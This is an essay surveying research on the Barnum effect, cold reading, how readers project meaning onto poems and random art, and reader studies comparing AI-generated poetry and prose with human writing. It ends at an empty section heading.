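Trust in testing may matter more than general trustfulness. Rutledge divided his students by how much confidence they had expressed beforehand in the three sources of interpretation. The more confident half rated the sketch 85.9% accurate, and the less confident half 72.2%. Confidence was unrelated to grades or years of college, so it didn't simply reflect a lack of schooling. *Cognitive Mechanisms of the Barnum Effect in Personality Tests* (Gao and Qi, 2025) reports a similar pattern for the MBTI, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into personality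 types. The effect appeared at every level of familiarity with the test and was stronger in people who believed in personality tests.

### Whether people think the sketch is only about them

Forer suspected that people accept a general description as their own without noticing that it also applies to everyone else. Ziv and Nevenhaus (1972) and Hampson and colleagues (1978) tested this by asking people to rate how true a personality sketch, supposedly written for them, was of themselves and of people in general. In both studies, people rated it truer of themselves. Snyder called this the illusion of uniqueness.

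Greene thought that accuracy ratings were the wrong way to measure whether people accept a sketch as their own, because a person can find a description accurate without believing that it singles them out. In 1977 he asked students directly whether the sketch described them as a unique person. They said that it was accurate but did not describe them as unique, and that it could apply equally well to their classmates. Similarly, in Harris and Greene's 1984 comparison of stock sketches with real test results, students rated the stock sketch as more accurate but less individual than a version with their real scores reversed.

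Snyder and two colleagues criticized Greene's methods and statistics in 1978. Greene conceded that the methods could be better but stood by his conclusion, and he and his co-workers repeated the conclusion in 1980 with two experiments on 58 students. Danis argued from those results that 49 of the 58 had failed to see that the sketch wasn't unique to them. But her count comes from comparisons between group averages, which don't show what each person realized.

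Rutledge's students also seem to contradict Greene, because those who rated the sketch as more accurate tended to rate it as more uniquely descriptive, with a correlation of 0.76. But the uniqueness question opened with a statement that someone had tried to make the profile fit them as unique individuals. And a high correlation doesn't mean the two ratings were equally high. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the uniqueness ratings were about 73 in the more confident half and 53 in the less confident half, which is 13 and 20 points below the accuracy ratings. The scales had different labels, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Greene's view that people find these sketches more accurate than individual.

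Dickson and Kelly suggest that the two sides were measuring different things. Asking people how well a sketch fits others doesn't raise the possibility that it is accurate but not unique. Greene's question does, and some people may make the distinction only because he pointed it out. This seems the best reading of the dispute, since it explains both sets of results. It also means that people can see how general a sketch is but may not think about it until someone asks.

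Most statements are neither true of everyone nor unique to one person. In Forer's class, for example, 23 of the 39 students said that they had a great deal of unused capacity. Dickson and Kelly's other suggestion, that a statement someone accepts may also have to be unique to them, therefore works less well. It is based on Baucom and Greene's finding that people do not regard many Barnum statements as universally true.

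People can be right to rate a statement as truer of themselves than of others. Each of those 23 students could correctly say that it fitted them better than it fitted the class as a whole. The mistake shows up in the averages. Danis's 22 students with the favorable sketch gave it an average of 7.29 for themselves and 5.70 for most people. If they were right about themselves, the two averages should have been about the same, unless psychology students really are more admirable than most people. There was almost no such gap for the unfavorable sketch, so the illusion of uniqueness may have a lot in common with people's habit of thinking that they are better than average. A weakness of Danis's study is that all the students rated themselves first, but Greene's group varied the order in 1980 and found that it made no difference.

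### Where the mistake lies

Dickson and Kelly object to calling people gullible for accepting Barnum statements. People accept many of these statements because they fit, and people should accept true statements about themselves. Dickson and Kelly contrast them with "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey," which hardly anyone would accept. Another psychologist, Layne, described the effect as "people rating accurate descriptions of themselves as accurate descriptions of themselves."

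Layne and Michels recognized that Layne's view does not easily explain why the "for you" label raises the statements' ratings, since the statements are equally true without it. A description can also change how people see themselves. In a 1974 study, people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance, then filled in part of a personality questionnaire. Those who had read that they were dominant rated themselves as more dominant. If a psychologist then compared the profile with the questionnaire, the two would agree partly because the reader had seen the profile first.

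People who accept a vague description of themselves may also wrongly conclude that the test behind it is good. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976) told people that a general sketch came from psychology, handwriting analysis or astrology. People accepted it equally in all three cases, and more than when they thought it was generally true of people. Afterwards they had more faith in the method they had been told about and thought more highly of the diagnostician's skill, although the sketch was the same every time and so gave them no evidence about either.

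People can accept a vague statement as true of themselves without thinking that it describes them in particular. In an experiment at Harvard in the 1950s, Hyman and his students gave all the participants Forer's sketch, telling half that it was an astrological reading and half that it came from a new test, the Harvard Basic Personality Profile. Both groups accepted the individual statements equally, but the group that believed in the new test rated the sketch as a whole significantly higher and thought that it described them in particular. The astrology group said, correctly, that the statements would fit anyone. Their low opinion of astrology had led them to notice this. Hyman says that students were more skeptical of astrology then than in the 1970s, which may be why Snyder and colleagues found no such difference.

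Gonthier and Thomassin (2024), in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, examined the test itself in a much larger sample. Five cohorts of psychology undergraduates, totaling 2,269 students, took a short fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, the students read that the test was validated and state-of-the-art. It had 30 items such as "I tend to procrastinate," followed by a list of 20 life dreams that included living forever and winning the lottery. Everyone then got a general description unrelated to their answers.

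On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the test's effectiveness 3.59 on average, compared with 4.31 in Forer's class, and 85% rated it above the neutral point. 77% said that they would be willing to use the test as psychologists. Agreeing that you procrastinate is harmless, but Forer worried that psychologists would use a test on patients because they agreed with its description of themselves. The study had no group that saw the same description without the claims about the test, so it doesn't show how much those claims contributed.

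The exercise may also have been good teaching. Students who did it reported more interest in the course and got higher grades, although students who do an online exercise before a course starts may be keener to begin with.

### Cold reading

In the experiments above, people read a fixed text, but a fortune-teller who uses cold reading can change the text while the client listens. Hyman read palms as a teenager to earn money and came to believe in palmistry. Then a professional mentalist suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their lines indicated. He tried this on a few, and his readings were just as successful.

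A cold reader starts from what he can see. Hyman retells a story from the 1930s about a young woman in a cheap black dress who wore a wedding ring, expensive jewelry and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader guessed, apparently correctly, that she was a widow whose husband had left her without money, that she now worked on her feet, and that a man had proposed to her but she felt guilty about marrying again so soon. He told her to go ahead with the marriage.

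When there is less to see, the reader begins with general remarks about love, money or health, and watches the client's eyes and posture. If a remark gets no reaction, he drops it. He also phrases statements as questions, which Hyman calls fishing. If the client says yes, he restates the question as an assertion, and if she adds details, he repeats them later in other words. Clients tend to forget where the details came from. Hyman once watched a client talk for about three-quarters of a tea-leaf reading. Afterwards she insisted that she hadn't said a word, and praised the reader for knowing things she had told him herself.

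Hyman considers it most important that the person giving the reading explain at the start that words are imprecise, and that the client must work out what each statement means in her own life. If the reading fails, it is then her fault. If it succeeds, she will remember it with the details she supplied and credit the reader with them.

A cold reader gets real information about the client by watching and fishing, so the later part of a good reading is tailored to her. The client's own interpretation can work even if the reader knows nothing about her. Hyman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people told a counselor in another room about a personal problem, then asked him yes-or-no questions. The answers came from a table of random numbers, but most people were still sure that the counselor understood their problem and had given them sound advice. They had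 put the details into their questions, and they found reasons for the answers.

It is harder to know how well cold reading works in practice. Hyman's stories are about successes, and the widow's story reached him through a magician. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading* says there are few systematic descriptions of the methods and that people tend to overestimate what the basic techniques can achieve. Dickson and Kelly noted in 1985 that researchers had mostly studied students and had not adequately examined one-to-one sessions.

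Hyman argues that clients accept vague statements by using the same abilities that people need to understand any sentence, not because they are stupid. People need these abilities because words rarely contain everything that a listener has to know. He cites an experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a remark about a little rebellion being a good thing now and then. They took "rebellion" to mean minor agitation when they thought that Thomas Jefferson had written the remark, and violent revolution when they thought that Lenin had. Both readings were sensible, given what people knew about the two men.

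Hyman compares the client's task to making sense of a poem, where the reader also builds a meaning from her own memories and experience. The comparison applies only to the interpreting, because a poet, unlike a cold reader, can't watch someone's reaction and change a line that is already in print.

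## How readers and viewers fill in a work of art

Readers have to connect a poem with their own lives without help from the poet. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the English critic I. A. Richards published many comments from readers who had only the words of a poem to interpret.

### What readers brought to unsigned poems

Richards gave about four hundred Cambridge students thirteen poems without the poets' names, mixing well-known poets with obscure ones. He handed out four at a time, hinted that they might be a mixed lot, and collected anonymous comments a week later. About 60% of the students wrote comments. Most of those who did were undergraduates studying English, and nearly all had read each poem at least four times.

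One poem urges people to live by deeds and feelings instead of years, and contains the line "We should count time by heart-throbs." One reader liked it because it summed up their Socialist creed. Another immediately thought of a poem by Julian Grenfell. A third felt a great intimacy with the author and pictured the two of them in a room at night, with the curtains drawn and a log fire. Readers even disagreed about how the poem sounded, with one hearing the words almost tumbling over each other and another hearing a gentle motion.

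Richards named two of the habits he found. A mnemonic irrelevance occurs when a poem reminds the reader of a personal scene or event unrelated to the poem. He put the Socialist and the Grenfell enthusiast in this category. A stock response is a set of views and feelings the reader had ready before reading the poem, so more of the response comes from the reader than from the poet. Richards compared triggering one to pressing a button that starts a record.

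Richards did not want readers to shut out memories that were genuine and relevant. In another poem he discussed, "glittering" mountains recede into a sunset. He pointed out that mountains don't glitter when the sun is that low, and he thought readers let the word pass because it is a stock description of icy peaks. A reader who remembered a real mountain sunset would have noticed the mistake. Specific memories can therefore make people more critical of a poem, just as Davies's students gave Forer's statements lower ratings after listing examples from their lives that didn't fit.

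Richards chose which comments to print and left out most of the noncommittal ones. The book shows the range of things readers do with a poem, but it is a poor guide to how often they do each one.

### Filling gaps by shared rules

A gap is something a work leaves unsaid or undetermined for the reader or viewer to fill in. The German theorist Wolfgang Iser (1972), in *The Reading Process*, made gaps central to his account of reading. Literariness' *Key Theories of Wolfgang Iser* (2018) explains that gaps include unwritten implications and frustrated expectations. Readers keep guessing what will come next and revising what they thought had happened. On a second reading they know the ending, so they make connections they had missed. Iser compared readers of a text to people looking at the night sky, who see the same stars but draw different lines between them.

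Readers can fill in the gaps in a story without applying it to themselves. If a character in a novel packs a suitcase after a quarrel and the next chapter opens in another city, the reader supplies the journey and probably the motive, without needing to think about their own life. But when Forer's students read that they had a great deal of unused capacity, the missing detail was a fact about themselves.

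A classroom exercise by the American critic Stanley Fish shows how much people can fill in without applying any of it to themselves. *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One* describes two classes he taught in the same room in Buffalo in 1971. The first class's assignment was still on the blackboard, a column of literary and language scholars' surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman. The last had a question mark after it because Fish wasn't sure of the spelling. He drew a frame around the list and wrote "p. 43" above it. Then he told the second class, which had been studying seventeenth-century religious poetry, that the list was a religious poem.

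The students began interpreting it at once. They took Jacobs as a reference to Jacob's ladder to heaven, Rosenbaum (rose tree) as the Virgin Mary, and Thorne as the crown of thorns. They thought Ohman could be "omen," "oh man" or "amen," and had real trouble only with Hayes.

One student counted the letters and wrongly found that S, O and N were the most prominent. In the list as Fish gives it, A, E, N and O each appear four times, while S and H each appear three times. The student seems to have been looking for a reference to the Son and stopped counting after finding those three letters.

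Fish concludes that readers make poems instead of decoding them, but he denies that they do so privately. His students used methods their teachers had taught them, such as assuming that every word matters and that a single purpose unites the whole. He says he repeated the exercise at nine or ten universities with the same results, even when people knew the list had been an assignment.

He also claims that any list of names would work, and offers Temple, Jordan, Seymour, Daniels, Star and Church as another example. At least five of these already have religious associations, so this list is an easier test of his claim than six names like Hayes would be.

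### Memories that come up during reading

In *Personal Resonance to Literature*, the Danish psychologists Seilman and Larsen (1989) studied the memories that texts bring back. Ten psychology students read a short story by the Swedish writer Pär Lagerkvist, and ten others read a book chapter about population growth, each about 3,000 words long. Whenever the text reminded them of something they had experienced or heard about, the students made a pencil mark and read on. Afterwards they answered questions about each mark.

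Readers made 135 marks while reading the story and 137 while reading the chapter, or about one per reader every 220 words. For the story, 61.5% of the memories were of events the reader had taken part in and 24.6% were of things they had only read or heard about, compared with 33.1% and 44.1% for the chapter.

Seilman and Larsen think a text feels personal when it draws on readers' memories of things they have done. Their results fit this idea but don't test it directly, because they didn't ask whether either text felt personal. The students also rated the memories from the two texts as about equally important, vivid and emotional. The topic may explain the difference, since a chapter on world population gives readers little reason to remember things they did themselves.

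Later research suggests that readers can use only the experience they have. Kuzmičová and Bálint, in *Personal relevance in story reading*, review a study by Halász in which a story for adults reminded teenagers of surprisingly little from their own lives. In another study, Larsen and László gave Danish and Hungarian readers a Hungarian story about an arbitrary abuse of power, with no obvious setting. A larger share of the memories recalled by the Hungarians, who lived behind the Iron Curtain, were of vivid events they had experienced themselves. Readers also appreciated the story more when their memories were unpleasant.

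Artists have long tried to bring old stories closer to their audiences. Early modern painters showed the apostles eating roasts or eel at the Last Supper, and directors have put Romeo and Juliet in bomber jackets. Experiments on such matching have had mixed results. De Graaf had people read about a young woman with cancer who lived either at home or in a student house. Readers felt more similar to her, and more at risk of cancer, when her living arrangements matched their own. But Cohen and colleagues could not replicate the effect of similarity on how strongly readers identify with a character. Bortolussi and colleagues found that readers didn't rate stories more highly when the main character shared their gender.

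Personal experience also affects how people respond to film, though not always in the same direction. In a study by Sperduti and colleagues, people watched video clips labeled as true or fictional. The "true" label made the experience more intense only when the clip showed something pleasant that the viewer had experienced.

A memory can also distract people from the work, as when a story reminds a reader of a chore at home, an example Kuzmičová and Bálint give. Sikora, Kuiken and Miall studied readers of Coleridge's *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* and found that people who had suffered a severe loss some time ago related its themes of death to themselves more deeply. A loss less than two years old had no positive effect on whether the poem changed how they saw themselves. Kuiken, Miall and Sikora (2004) had earlier described a kind of reading that alters a person's understanding of everyday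 life, especially after a personal crisis. The woman who reads a haiku about loss while clearing out her mother's house may be moved by it, but these results suggest it could be too soon for the poem to change her much.

### Vague wording or concrete detail

A vague line fits more people's lives, but a concrete detail may be better at bringing back a particular memory. The best evidence on general wording comes from Orvell, Kross and Gelman (2020), in *“You” speaks to me*. They studied the "you" that means people in general, as in "you live, you learn." They compared 1,120 passages from 56 novels in Oprah Winfrey's book club, some that Kindle users had often highlighted and others from the same books that users had not highlighted.

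The general "you" appeared in 26% of the highlighted passages and 3% of the others. "I," "me," "my" or "mine" appeared in 29% of the highlighted passages and 44% of the others. But writers may use "you" mainly when saying something quotable, so the researchers ran experiments in which people rated how much a passage resonated with them, from 1 to 5. The first row below compares different passages. The other rows compare versions of the same sentences that differ only in the pronoun or noun and the matching grammar.

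| Comparison | People | With "you" | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages with "you" and unhighlighted ones without | 363 | 2.88 | 2.14 |
| Highlighted passages, "you" or "I" | 300 | 2.63 | 2.56 |
| New statements, "you" or "I" | 199 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| New statements, "you" or "I" (repeat) | 346 | 2.99 | 2.91 |
| New statements, "you" or "people" | 345 | 3.04 | 2.95 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Changing only the wording moved the ratings by 0.07 to 0.09 points, about a tenth of the 0.74-point difference between the highlighted and unhighlighted passages. Most of that difference must therefore come from something else, presumably what the passages were about. The word "you" also raises ratings much less than telling people that a sketch is about them, which adds at least half a point in Hyman's typical figures, although Hyman's ratings measured accuracy.

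Another advantage of general statements is that they allow exceptions. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* explains that a single boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks." Similarly, a reader who has failed to learn from an experience can still accept "you live, you learn."

But people can highlight a sentence because they agree with it, even if it brings back no memories. The studies that recorded memories give more support to the idea that detail prompts them. Seilman and Larsen noticed that descriptive passages in the Lagerkvist story brought back relatively many memories, while passages of action and conversation brought back almost none. They hadn't planned this comparison and give no counts. According to Kuzmičová and Bálint, Cupchik and colleagues found that stylistically complex passages called up more emotional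 memories than plainer ones.

These results are consistent with the memory-match formula. In the formula, every added detail makes a match less likely because a memory must fit all the details at once, but a line may need only one of its details to remind a reader of something. A reader who has never seen a brown suitcase on a snowy platform may still remember a suitcase, a station or a father. Suppose each detail in a line has a 20% chance of bringing back a memory, independently of the others. A line with one detail then reminds 20% of readers of something, and a line with four reminds 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%.

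Which memories a work brings up may matter more than how many. In a study by Therman, a story whose main theme was mental illness in a family mostly reminded readers of ordinary or repeated experiences, but these were not enough to make it feel deeply relevant. It felt that way only when it reminded readers of a single, emotionally charged experience connected with the theme.

On this evidence, concrete detail is probably better at calling up memories than general wording, which makes a sentence easier to agree with. None of these researchers tested this directly by comparing how many memories vaguer and more detailed versions of the same passage brought back.

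### The sketch and the poem compared

Someone who comes across a poem in a book is in a different position from Forer's students.

| Condition | Forer's sketch | A poem in a book |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about the reader | In every statement | Usually none |
| A "for you" label | The student's name at the top | None, unless someone gives or dedicates the poem |
| Flattery | Mixed with mild criticism | Sometimes present, but not necessary |
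| Vagueness | Makes most of the statements easy to accept | Often helps, but a detailed poem can move people too |
| A trusted source | The class teacher | Sometimes a famous author |

Vagueness carries over best. The haiku about loss, like the sketch, can suit many readers because it leaves out the particulars.

The appeal of flattery in personality sketches carries over only partly to art. The heart-throbs poem contrasts people of great spirit with "the small in soul." One of Richards's readers complained that the small in soul were the people he or she met most often. Another disliked the poem and felt "ridiculously morally dignified" reading it aloud. But people can also enjoy sadness in a poem or story that they would resent in a report on their character. They usually prefer a favorable sketch of themselves to an unfavorable one, yet the Danish and Hungarian readers liked their story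 more when it brought back bad experiences.

A trusted source can persuade people to look for meaning. Fish's students probably wouldn't have interpreted a list of surnames if their teacher hadn't called it a poem. But people can find meaning without knowing who the author is, since Richards's readers found plenty to say about poems with no name on them. Research on personality sketches has also mostly found that the source makes little difference.

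Most poems have no "for you" label, but people can add one. If a man sends his sister a poem because it reminded him of her, she has good reason to think it is about her in some sense. She learns something true about her brother's thoughts from the label, even if the poet died long before either of them was born.

The main difference is that a poem doesn't usually claim to describe its reader, so people can be moved by it without believing something false, as Forer's students did about their test. The woman who connects the haiku with her mother is moved by her own memories. Many people also interpreted Fish's list of surnames even though they knew where it came from.

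Readers may still think a poem contains something that they brought to it, as the reader by the imaginary log fire may have done. They may also judge a poem good because it agrees with them. The Socialist who praised the heart-throbs poem for summing up a creed was doing something close to personal validation. This reader's agreement is good evidence that the poem fits the creed but weak evidence of its quality.

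### Open and generic works

Many works leave room for the reader. An open work supports several definite readings, each of which a reader can defend by pointing to the words, while a generic work supports only familiar responses.

Richards thought that four of his thirteen poems, including the heart-throbs poem, consisted of stock responses, and wrote that each "might well have been written by a committee." He contrasted them with a sonnet by John Donne, in which he could hardly find seven words in a row without a personal twist. Readers rarely misunderstood the four poems. Richards observed that such poems are often very popular because they require no new outlook, though they can annoy people who have recently outgrown the stock response.

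Readers of a generic poem can have very different associations and still agree on what it says. The heart-throbs poem made one person think of socialism and another of a log fire, but its readers largely agreed on the message and argued about whether it was true and well expressed. Careful readers of an open poem can disagree about the message itself.

Another way to tell them apart is to change some of the words. The haiku that Bicking got from a language model has a river that forgets and stones that remember. A version with a road that forgets and trees that remember would probably suit the same readers about as well. If Richards was right about Donne's sonnet, similar changes would damage it much more.

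An open work can also surprise its readers. In the blog post *What is interesting writing and can LLMs create it?*, Jessica associates good poetry with defied expectations that lead to "some unexpected sense of familiarity or recognition." *What is literariness?* draws on studies of readers to give a similar account, in which striking features of a text make familiar things seem strange, and readers then revise what those things mean to them. A generic poem lets people feel recognition without having to rethink what anything means to them.

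Fish's list of surnames is consistent with this distinction, even though his students defended a detailed reading of a list that nobody had written as a poem. They found in it only the Christian symbols they had spent weeks learning to look for. The details were ingenious, but the response was as familiar to them as a noble sentiment about heart-throbs was to Richards's readers.

Richards thought that people need a large stock of familiar responses, since nobody has the energy to work out a new response to everything, and that some of them suit their occasions well. He also saw that familiar responses had commercial value, and worried in a footnote that his work might help young poets increase their sales by giving them formulas for "nation-wide appeal."

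## What people find in random pictures and machine-made poems

Fish's students found a religious poem in a list that a teacher had written for another purpose. Other researchers have tested how much meaning people find in pictures with no intended meaning and in poems written by language models.

### Profound titles on random pictures

Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, ran four studies with 818 people in total. They made abstract pictures with two websites whose drawing tools behave partly at random, so the user controls only the colors and rough shapes. A program generated titles such as "Evolving Model of Dreams" by stringing together words common in the art world. The researchers discarded eight titles that referred to something specific, such as "Crying Boy in a Corner," leaving only vague ones. They call this kind of language pseudo-profound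 bullshit, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as talk produced without concern for truth.

In the first study, 200 students rated 142 pictures from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). About half of the pictures had a title. The second study added mundane titles that described a picture's physical properties, such as "Objects in Tint." The third added abstract works from the website of the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

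| Pictures | Profound title | Mundane title | No title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, first study | 2.60 | not used | 2.31 |
| Computer-generated, second study | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Computer-generated, third study | 2.34 | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| Museum works, third study | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

The profound titles raised the pictures' ratings by 0.23 to 0.38 points, and the mundane titles made almost no difference. The students may have been partly rating the titles, since the profound ones scored 3.49 on their own in the second study, well above the pictures. But they weren't simply averaging the title and the picture, because the mundane titles scored only 1.77 on their own and would have lowered the ratings. A profound title may give people an idea to look for in a picture, though nobody asked the students what they saw.

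The picture mattered more than the title. Museum works with no title scored 2.76, while computer-generated pictures scored 2.34 even with a profound title.

Some people find depth more readily than others. In the first study, students who found random sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" profound also tended to find the random pictures profound (the correlations were 0.58 for titled pictures and 0.52 for untitled ones). This doesn't seem to be because some students rated everything highly, since ratings of the pictures correlated at only 0.10 and 0.20 with ratings of plain facts, such as that newborn babies need constant attention. In the fourth study, people who were impressed by random sentences also tended to be impressed by real sentences from exhibition descriptions and art historians' essays.

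A study in real galleries found a much smaller effect. Urbanek, Borkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Bullshit (Sometimes) Makes the Art (Slightly) More Attractive*, gave booklets to 107 visitors at exhibitions by four artists. The booklets described each painting in simple, neutral, or vague and impressive language. Across more than 1,500 ratings, the language explained no more than 1% of the variance in how good visitors thought the paintings were or how much they thought they were worth. The painting, the artist, the visitor and whether the painting had a title together explained about half of the variance in the quality ratings and over 80% of the variance in the price estimates. The researchers concluded that experienced gallery-goers, at least, judge the art itself rather than its description.

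The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a difference that is easy to detect can still explain little of the variance. Suppose half the pictures in a study have a title that adds 0.29 points, as in Turpin's first study. The titles then contribute a variance of (0.29/2)², or about 0.021. Assuming single ratings on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, their total variance is 1.21, and the titles explain about 1.7% of it. The gallery visitors also had a description for every painting, so that study compared kinds of language and did not test the effect of having a description at all.

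Neither study measured whether people felt that the works were relevant to their own lives. A student can think that a picture called "The Deaf Echo" has deep meaning without connecting it to anything personal.

### Emotion and purpose in random patterns

Theresa Demmer and colleagues came a little closer to measuring felt relevance by asking people about their emotions. In *Does an emotional connection to art really require a human artist?* (2023), they showed 48 people abstract black-and-white pictures. Human artists had made some of them to convey particular emotions, and a random number generator had made the others. The team deliberately avoided AI because a model trained on human pictures would have introduced human influence, according to the University of Vienna's *People Experience Emotions with Computer-Generated Art*. Before each picture, people read that a human or a computer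 had made it, and this label was correct half the time.

In *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human- and AI-made art* (Hedrih, 2023), each participant saw 14 pictures made by humans and 10 made by a computer, all grids of 32 by 32 squares. People felt at least some emotion at 77% of the pictures, and in 57% of cases they thought the maker had intended to convey emotion. They often thought this of the random grids too. A random number generator has no intentions, so the viewers must have supplied those themselves. However, the questionnaire asked which emotions the maker had meant to convey, which may have encouraged people to name one.

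Accounts of the study differ on whether human-made pictures moved people more. The abstract and the press release report stronger emotions for pictures made by a human, and the press release adds that this held even when those pictures were mislabeled. According to Hedrih, the intensity of people's emotions didn't differ significantly, and whether they felt anything depended mainly on the label. The study had only 48 participants and used simple pictures, so it is better evidence that people find emotion in random patterns than that they find more emotion in human work.

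People can often tell purposeful pictures from less purposeful ones, though. Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner, in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011), showed students pairs of abstract paintings, one by a professional artist and one by a child or an animal. *A child couldn't paint that* (Yong, 2011) reports that the 72 students chose the professional's work between 60% and 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They still preferred it when the researchers swapped the labels, so that a painting by an artist such as Mark Rothko might be labeled "monkey." Students who chose the professional's work were also more likely to justify their choice by the artist's intentions.

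Famous painters may be unusually good at making their intentions visible, so in *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues (2025) used abstract paintings by adults with no art training, who had two minutes to make each one. They matched these with similar paintings by chimpanzees, and people identified the painter's species correctly 69% of the time. A second group rated the human paintings as more intentional, balanced and organized, but no more complex.

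The researchers also made versions of the paintings with the same set of colors and slightly blurred textures. Viewers rated, out of 100, how much the artist seemed to have intended to make a work of art. The chimpanzees' paintings scored about 14 points higher in the altered versions. Among the original paintings, the human ones scored only about 9 points higher than the chimpanzees'. The 14-point estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from nearly 0 to 27, but it suggests that viewers judge intention partly from surface features. Those features often indicate a human maker, but a computer filter can produce some of them too.

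### Poems by ChatGPT 3.5

The best-known experiment on machine-made poems is now mainly of historical interest, because it used ChatGPT 3.5. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published it in 2024 as *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They collected five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, avoiding each poet's most popular work. Then they asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, regardless of quality.

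In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and guessed which were real. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The five poems that people were least likely to call human were all by human poets.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by human poets and five by an AI program, on 14 qualities such as beauty and originality. One group was told that human poets had written all ten, another that an AI program had, and a third was told nothing about who wrote them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalyzed the third group's answers in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). These 230 people rated the quality of the machine-made poems at 5.30 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the human poems at 4.18. Across all three groups, every machine-made poem scored higher for overall quality than every human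 one. The machine-made poems did not score significantly higher for originality.

Porter and Machery think people liked the machine's poems because they were easier to understand. The one in the style of Sylvia Plath is plainly about sadness, and the one in the style of Walt Whitman is about the beauty of nature. But the real poem by T. S. Eliot satirizes a Boston newspaper that no longer exists. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about the machine's. Porter and Machery also suggest that people expected to like human poems more, so when they liked a poem, they took that as a sign that a human had written it.

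These readers preferred poems whose subject was plain, and complained when they couldn't work out what a poem was about. This counts against the idea that people like machine-made poems because the poems are vague and leave a lot for the reader to fill in.

But a poem can be clear and still fit almost anyone. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" is clear, and nearly all of Forer's students accepted it. A poem that is obviously about sadness is easy to follow and easy to apply to one's own life. Porter and Machery's explanation makes obscurity an unlikely reason for the machine's success, but general subject matter could still have helped. The 14 qualities in the experiment didn't include whether a poem reminded readers of their own lives. Researchers could ask readers that question about an easy poem on sadness in general and an equally easy one on a particular person's sadness,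 then compare the answers.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) objects to the word "indistinguishable" in the title of the study he criticizes. He gives a simple rule that classifies about 88% of the poems in the experiment correctly. The rule attributes Shakespearean sonnets, single couplets, and four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB to the machine. People did worse than chance because they didn't know what to look for, and Davis expects that they would score very high after seeing five examples of each kind.

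Davis found almost nothing original or interesting in the machine's fifty poems. One of the Chaucer imitations is just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one of the Dickinson imitations begins with a whole stanza that Dickinson wrote. Apart from the Shakespearean sonnets, the imitations don't resemble the poets' styles, though their mood is often roughly right. He compares them to the work of an untalented poet who has read only a one-sentence summary of each author.

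Still, Davis agrees with Porter and Machery about why people liked the machine's poems, and thinks it may be reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. He adds that most of the ten poets weren't writing for a mass audience. Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better against ChatGPT. If so, the experiment partly compared easy poems with hard ones. Richards's students had shown a similar taste in the 1920s. Davis quotes George Orwell's complaint that they praised bombast by Alfred Noyes and were cool toward Donne's sonnet.

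### Readers of newer models

Readers still struggle to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a poem when the model is newer. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, tested GPT-4.5 in Czech, which makes up very little of most models' training data. They cut off existing poems at a natural break and had the model write one more stanza, which they left unedited. A group of 126 Czech speakers read a mix of the model's stanzas and the poets' originals, but no one saw both versions of the same stanza. They correctly guessed whether a stanza was written by a poet or the model 45.8% of the time, and on average they rated the model's stanzas at least as highly as the poets'.

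One of the Czech poems, by Maria Iljašenko, describes two old acquaintances meeting in a jellyfish museum. The dead jellyfish may allude to the war memorial outside. GPT-4.5 continued this free verse in rhyme and added a moment that the researchers compare to clichéd love poetry in which time stops when two people's eyes meet. Far more readers will have had a moment like that than a meeting in a jellyfish museum. But the researchers asked whether people found each stanza meaningful, not whether it felt personal. The study's other category was nonsense verse, whose main appeal is unlikely to be a clear message.

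*Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports a similar result for poems from a model that had been through a poetry workshop. Fifty readers each judged three poems by established poets and three by the model. They judged 54% of the poets' poems and 52% of the model's to be written by a human. With only 150 judgments of each kind, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also picked the model's 18 poems from a set of 30.

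Studies of prose show that whether people prefer human or AI writing depends on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared human-written passages with AI-written ones. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing, with odds of nearly eight to one on quality. The other readers preferred the AI writing, with odds of 1.8 to one.

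The less specialized readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They preferred the AI writing overall, but their individual choices varied widely. Some of that variation may come from each reader's own experience and taste, but careless answers would also lower the figure.

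The reasons people give fit Porter and Machery's explanation. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that lay judges mostly looked at flow, organization and clarity, and often said a passage was "easier to follow." Experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of how readers judge short stories, also identified a group of mostly lay readers who cared about accessible text and rich language.

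Some of the expert writers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* learned that they had preferred an AI's passage to a human's, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. The study's models had extra training on high-quality books, so its results are better evidence of what AI can write than of the stock poem someone gets from a short request.

### The label effect

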